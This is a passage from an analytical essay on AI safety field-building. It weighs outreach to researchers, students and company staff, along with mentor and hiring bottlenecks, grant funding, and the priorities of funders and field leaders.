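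The estimate could also miss people who were persuaded. A researcher might leave a call believing for the first time that AI could be catastrophic, but go back to the same work. If asked whether the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety, they would truthfully say no.

In a better test, an organisation would make a randomly chosen half of the researchers who agree to a call wait six months for it, then compare what the two groups had done. If 20% of those who had the call had started a safety project or applied for a safety job, compared with 10% of those still waiting, the organisation would need about 400 people to detect the difference reliably. That is more than Arkose ever spoke to. At $1,000 to $2,200 a call, the trial would cost between $400,000 and $880,000. It could also finally produce a conversion rate by asking both groups about the risk of catastrophe before and after.

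### Which researchers to approach

Most of the 165,226 authors on UCL's list have probably never heard from anyone in AI safety. They are the largest audience, and there is some evidence that hearing the case for the first time affects people. More than half of Gates's interviewees accepted the alignment argument, and at the Harvard book event the people who had heard least beforehand changed their estimates most. But a randomly picked author would presumably be less likely to reply than the people Arkose chose. Arkose had also begun approaching computer-security specialists, and thought some astrophysicists might move into safety quickly because they already use machine learning on very large datasets.

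People who have heard the case and rejected it seem unlikely to be persuaded by hearing more. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate barely changed their views after eight weeks, and none of the self-described experts at Harvard raised their estimates. But both results predate the break-in of July 2026. Gates could easily find out whether the break-in made a difference by asking the 2022 interviewees again. If even those who wanted real examples remain unconcerned, explaining the argument again is unlikely to persuade them.

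The evidence on outreach to students comes mainly from former students. Asya Bergal works on bringing people into AI safety at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), she describes a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. A quarter of them named a university group among the four biggest influences on their careers. Her team found some of these people through the kinds of programme it wanted to assess, and the answers mostly reflect the years 2020 to 2022. The survey also left out anyone who had lost interest, so it could have produced the same result even if university groups had put off nine students for each one they inspired.

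Courses have a similar problem. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that BlueDot Impact has reached more than 7,000 people and that nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. Many would have done so anyway. The guide attributes nearly 100 of these careers to BlueDot by assuming that the courses made each person about 10% more likely to join the field, but nobody has measured that effect.

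Most students aren't researchers yet, so persuading them changes who the next researchers are rather than what current researchers think. That could matter more in a field that grows this fast, but it takes time. One commenter on Bergal's post, who expects AI to outdo the best human experts by about 2028, guessed that half of the people who take up safety in the next year will always be worse at research than AI systems. In reply to a similar worry, Bergal said that people often start doing useful work within a year, including some university students.

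Senior academics have responded well to money. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched a fund for alignment research in July 2025 and received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. One funded project is by economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour. AISI attracted the applicants without first having to persuade them that AI might kill everyone, and it doesn't say how many of them believe it. Some, such as Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero, were already committed to safety. Still, the response fits what Gates heard in 2022, that researchers need a specific problem or an incentive. A funder who mainly wants more research done may get it faster by offering grants than by arguing about extinction.

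Staff at the leading AI companies are a much smaller audience, and most have already heard the arguments at work. Few of those still unconvinced may be easy to persuade, but each one who is persuaded could do things that outsiders can't. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that the companies usually assign engineers they already employ to build safety methods into their products. Someone who trains in safety elsewhere will struggle to get such a job, so persuading an engineer who is already there may be easier than getting an outsider hired.

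How much this influence should count depends on what the outreach is for. Suppose the same effort would persuade either three academics or one company engineer. The academics are better for someone who wants more safety research, but the engineer may be worth more than 30 academics to someone who wants models tested more carefully before release. Mistakes with influential people also do more harm. 80,000 Hours warns that the most capable people may be the easiest to discourage, because they have high standards and good alternatives. It thinks few people give up on AI safety after one bad impression, but acknowledges that those who never get involved are hard to survey.

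### Whether the field could take them in

Even if outreach could still persuade thousands of researchers, safety organisations couldn't employ most of them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) gives an expected total of 2,000 to 2,500 people finishing safety fellowships in 2026. BlueDot Impact estimates that the whole field employs about 2,000. If the field grows by a quarter in a year, as its number of researchers has been doing, it will add about 500 jobs. Some people take several fellowships and others return to their old work, but the gap between fellows and new jobs is still large. MATS reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but it is one of the most selective programmes, and people from others may do worse.

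Mentors are scarcer than applicants. MATS heard that each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers. Organisations therefore hire people who need little help, even when they have money for more staff. MATS matches about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each programme. A student who wants to work on safety adds to the demand for mentors, but a professor who takes up the subject already has a salary and can eventually supervise others. This is a good reason to keep reaching out to experienced researchers, even if they are harder to persuade.

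But experienced people also find it hard to get jobs in AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 professionals from many fields who were trying to enter this one. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. An organisation received 670 applications for one post, yet many posts stay empty for months because employers would rather wait than risk a bad appointment. An established machine-learning researcher may have an easier time than a lawyer or a civil servant. Still, the field could easily lose researchers it has persuaded if they then face an eight-month hiring process.

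Grants let researchers work on safety without changing jobs, but there are too few of those as well. AISI funded 60 of its 800 or so applicants. It had planned another round for summer 2026, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* later described a similar programme as unlikely that year. AISI did expect to offer other academic grants.

Private funders have plenty of money. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports that Coefficient Giving gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026. But Coefficient Giving has too few people to assess proposals. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, it estimates that a new grantmaker would probably give away more than $30 million in their first year, and that this money would otherwise usually sit unspent for another year.

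These shortages matter only if newly persuaded researchers need a new job, a mentor or a grant. Even if fellowships are full, outreach could continue to encourage researchers to take the risk seriously, sign a letter or spend a few hours a month on a safety problem.

### Whether persuasion could be enough

The commenter who raised the low-hanging fruit point in 2022 thought persuasion was fairly likely to be badly inadequate as the main part of a strategy, even if many researchers remained reachable. The commenter argued that changing minds and culture is hard, even among clever people, and that changing an existing organisation is harder still. Persuading a company's researchers doesn't change who its investors are or slow down its competitors.

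One reply is that persuading a critical mass may be enough. The same commenter asked how many people could be persuaded, giving influential people more weight, and whether that would be enough to tip an organisation. In a threshold model the number needed can be small, but nobody has measured the threshold at any university or company, so we can't tell how close the companies whose staff signed the July 2026 letter were to a tipping point.

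Persuasion can also be combined with other strategies. The commenter pointed out that one group can make large demands of the AI industry while another makes small requests of researchers. Animal advocates are similarly divided between those who want to abolish animal farming and those who negotiate for better conditions, and they have long argued over whether the radicals help or harm the moderates. If researchers see the two groups as separate, a campaign for regulation need not ruin the outreach in the way Byrnes feared.

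Recruiting people to work on AI risk could also speed up AI progress. In the discussion of Bergal's post, one commenter argued that if the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic counts as a result of such recruitment, then recruitment has probably done far more harm than good so far. Bergal answered that anyone who blames recruitment for the companies should also credit it with the movement that takes catastrophic risk seriously, and that recruitment adds little to AI progress now that so much other money and talent is going into AI. A commenter from MATS reported that its alumni in safety jobs outnumber those working on AI capabilities by eight to one. The objection that recruitment speeds up AI is strongest for students, who might otherwise have become doctors or economists, and much weaker for researchers who already build AI systems.

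### What funders and field leaders want

Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving gave away over $150 million in 2025. Arkose needed $300,000, or 0.2% of that, to run for another year, so a general lack of money in the field can't explain why it closed. One reader of Arkose's closing announcement thought no other organisation was doing the same work.

Bergal would like to fund introductory workshops for academics, journalists and policymakers, programmes for mid-career professionals in the San Francisco Bay Area, and retreats for students. She doesn't mention cold emails to researchers. She also thinks that many of the people safety organisations are now hiring would do more good by starting projects that bring others in. Her team's job is to support such projects, so she has an obvious interest in this view. 80,000 Hours found similar opinions among leaders across the field, but it does this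 kind of work itself, and Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

A February 2026 survey of 59 people about to attend a summit for leaders of work on existential risk suggests different priorities. When asked which areas most needed significantly more resources, they favoured advocacy, policy, pressure on companies, and relations between the United States and China. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 options. This is only indirect evidence about outreach, but leaders who don't put more research first have less reason to fund efforts to turn academics into safety researchers. They might still fund efforts to persuade company staff, who can press their employers from inside.

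People at the summit also broadly agreed that the field is shorter of talent than of money. One respondent thought recruiting experienced people, who can start organisations and win over their colleagues, was much more important than recruiting juniors. The group was small, and critics complained that the organisers had invited too many like-minded people.

Money will probably become even less of a constraint. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could eventually give $37–100 billion a year across all causes. If even a small part went to AI safety, the difference between $1,000 and $2,200 a call would hardly matter, and funders could afford to spend far more on each senior researcher. Arkose had already chosen quality over rapid growth because it thought there were relatively few suitable people to approach and didn't want experienced professionals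 to see AI safety as a field for beginners.
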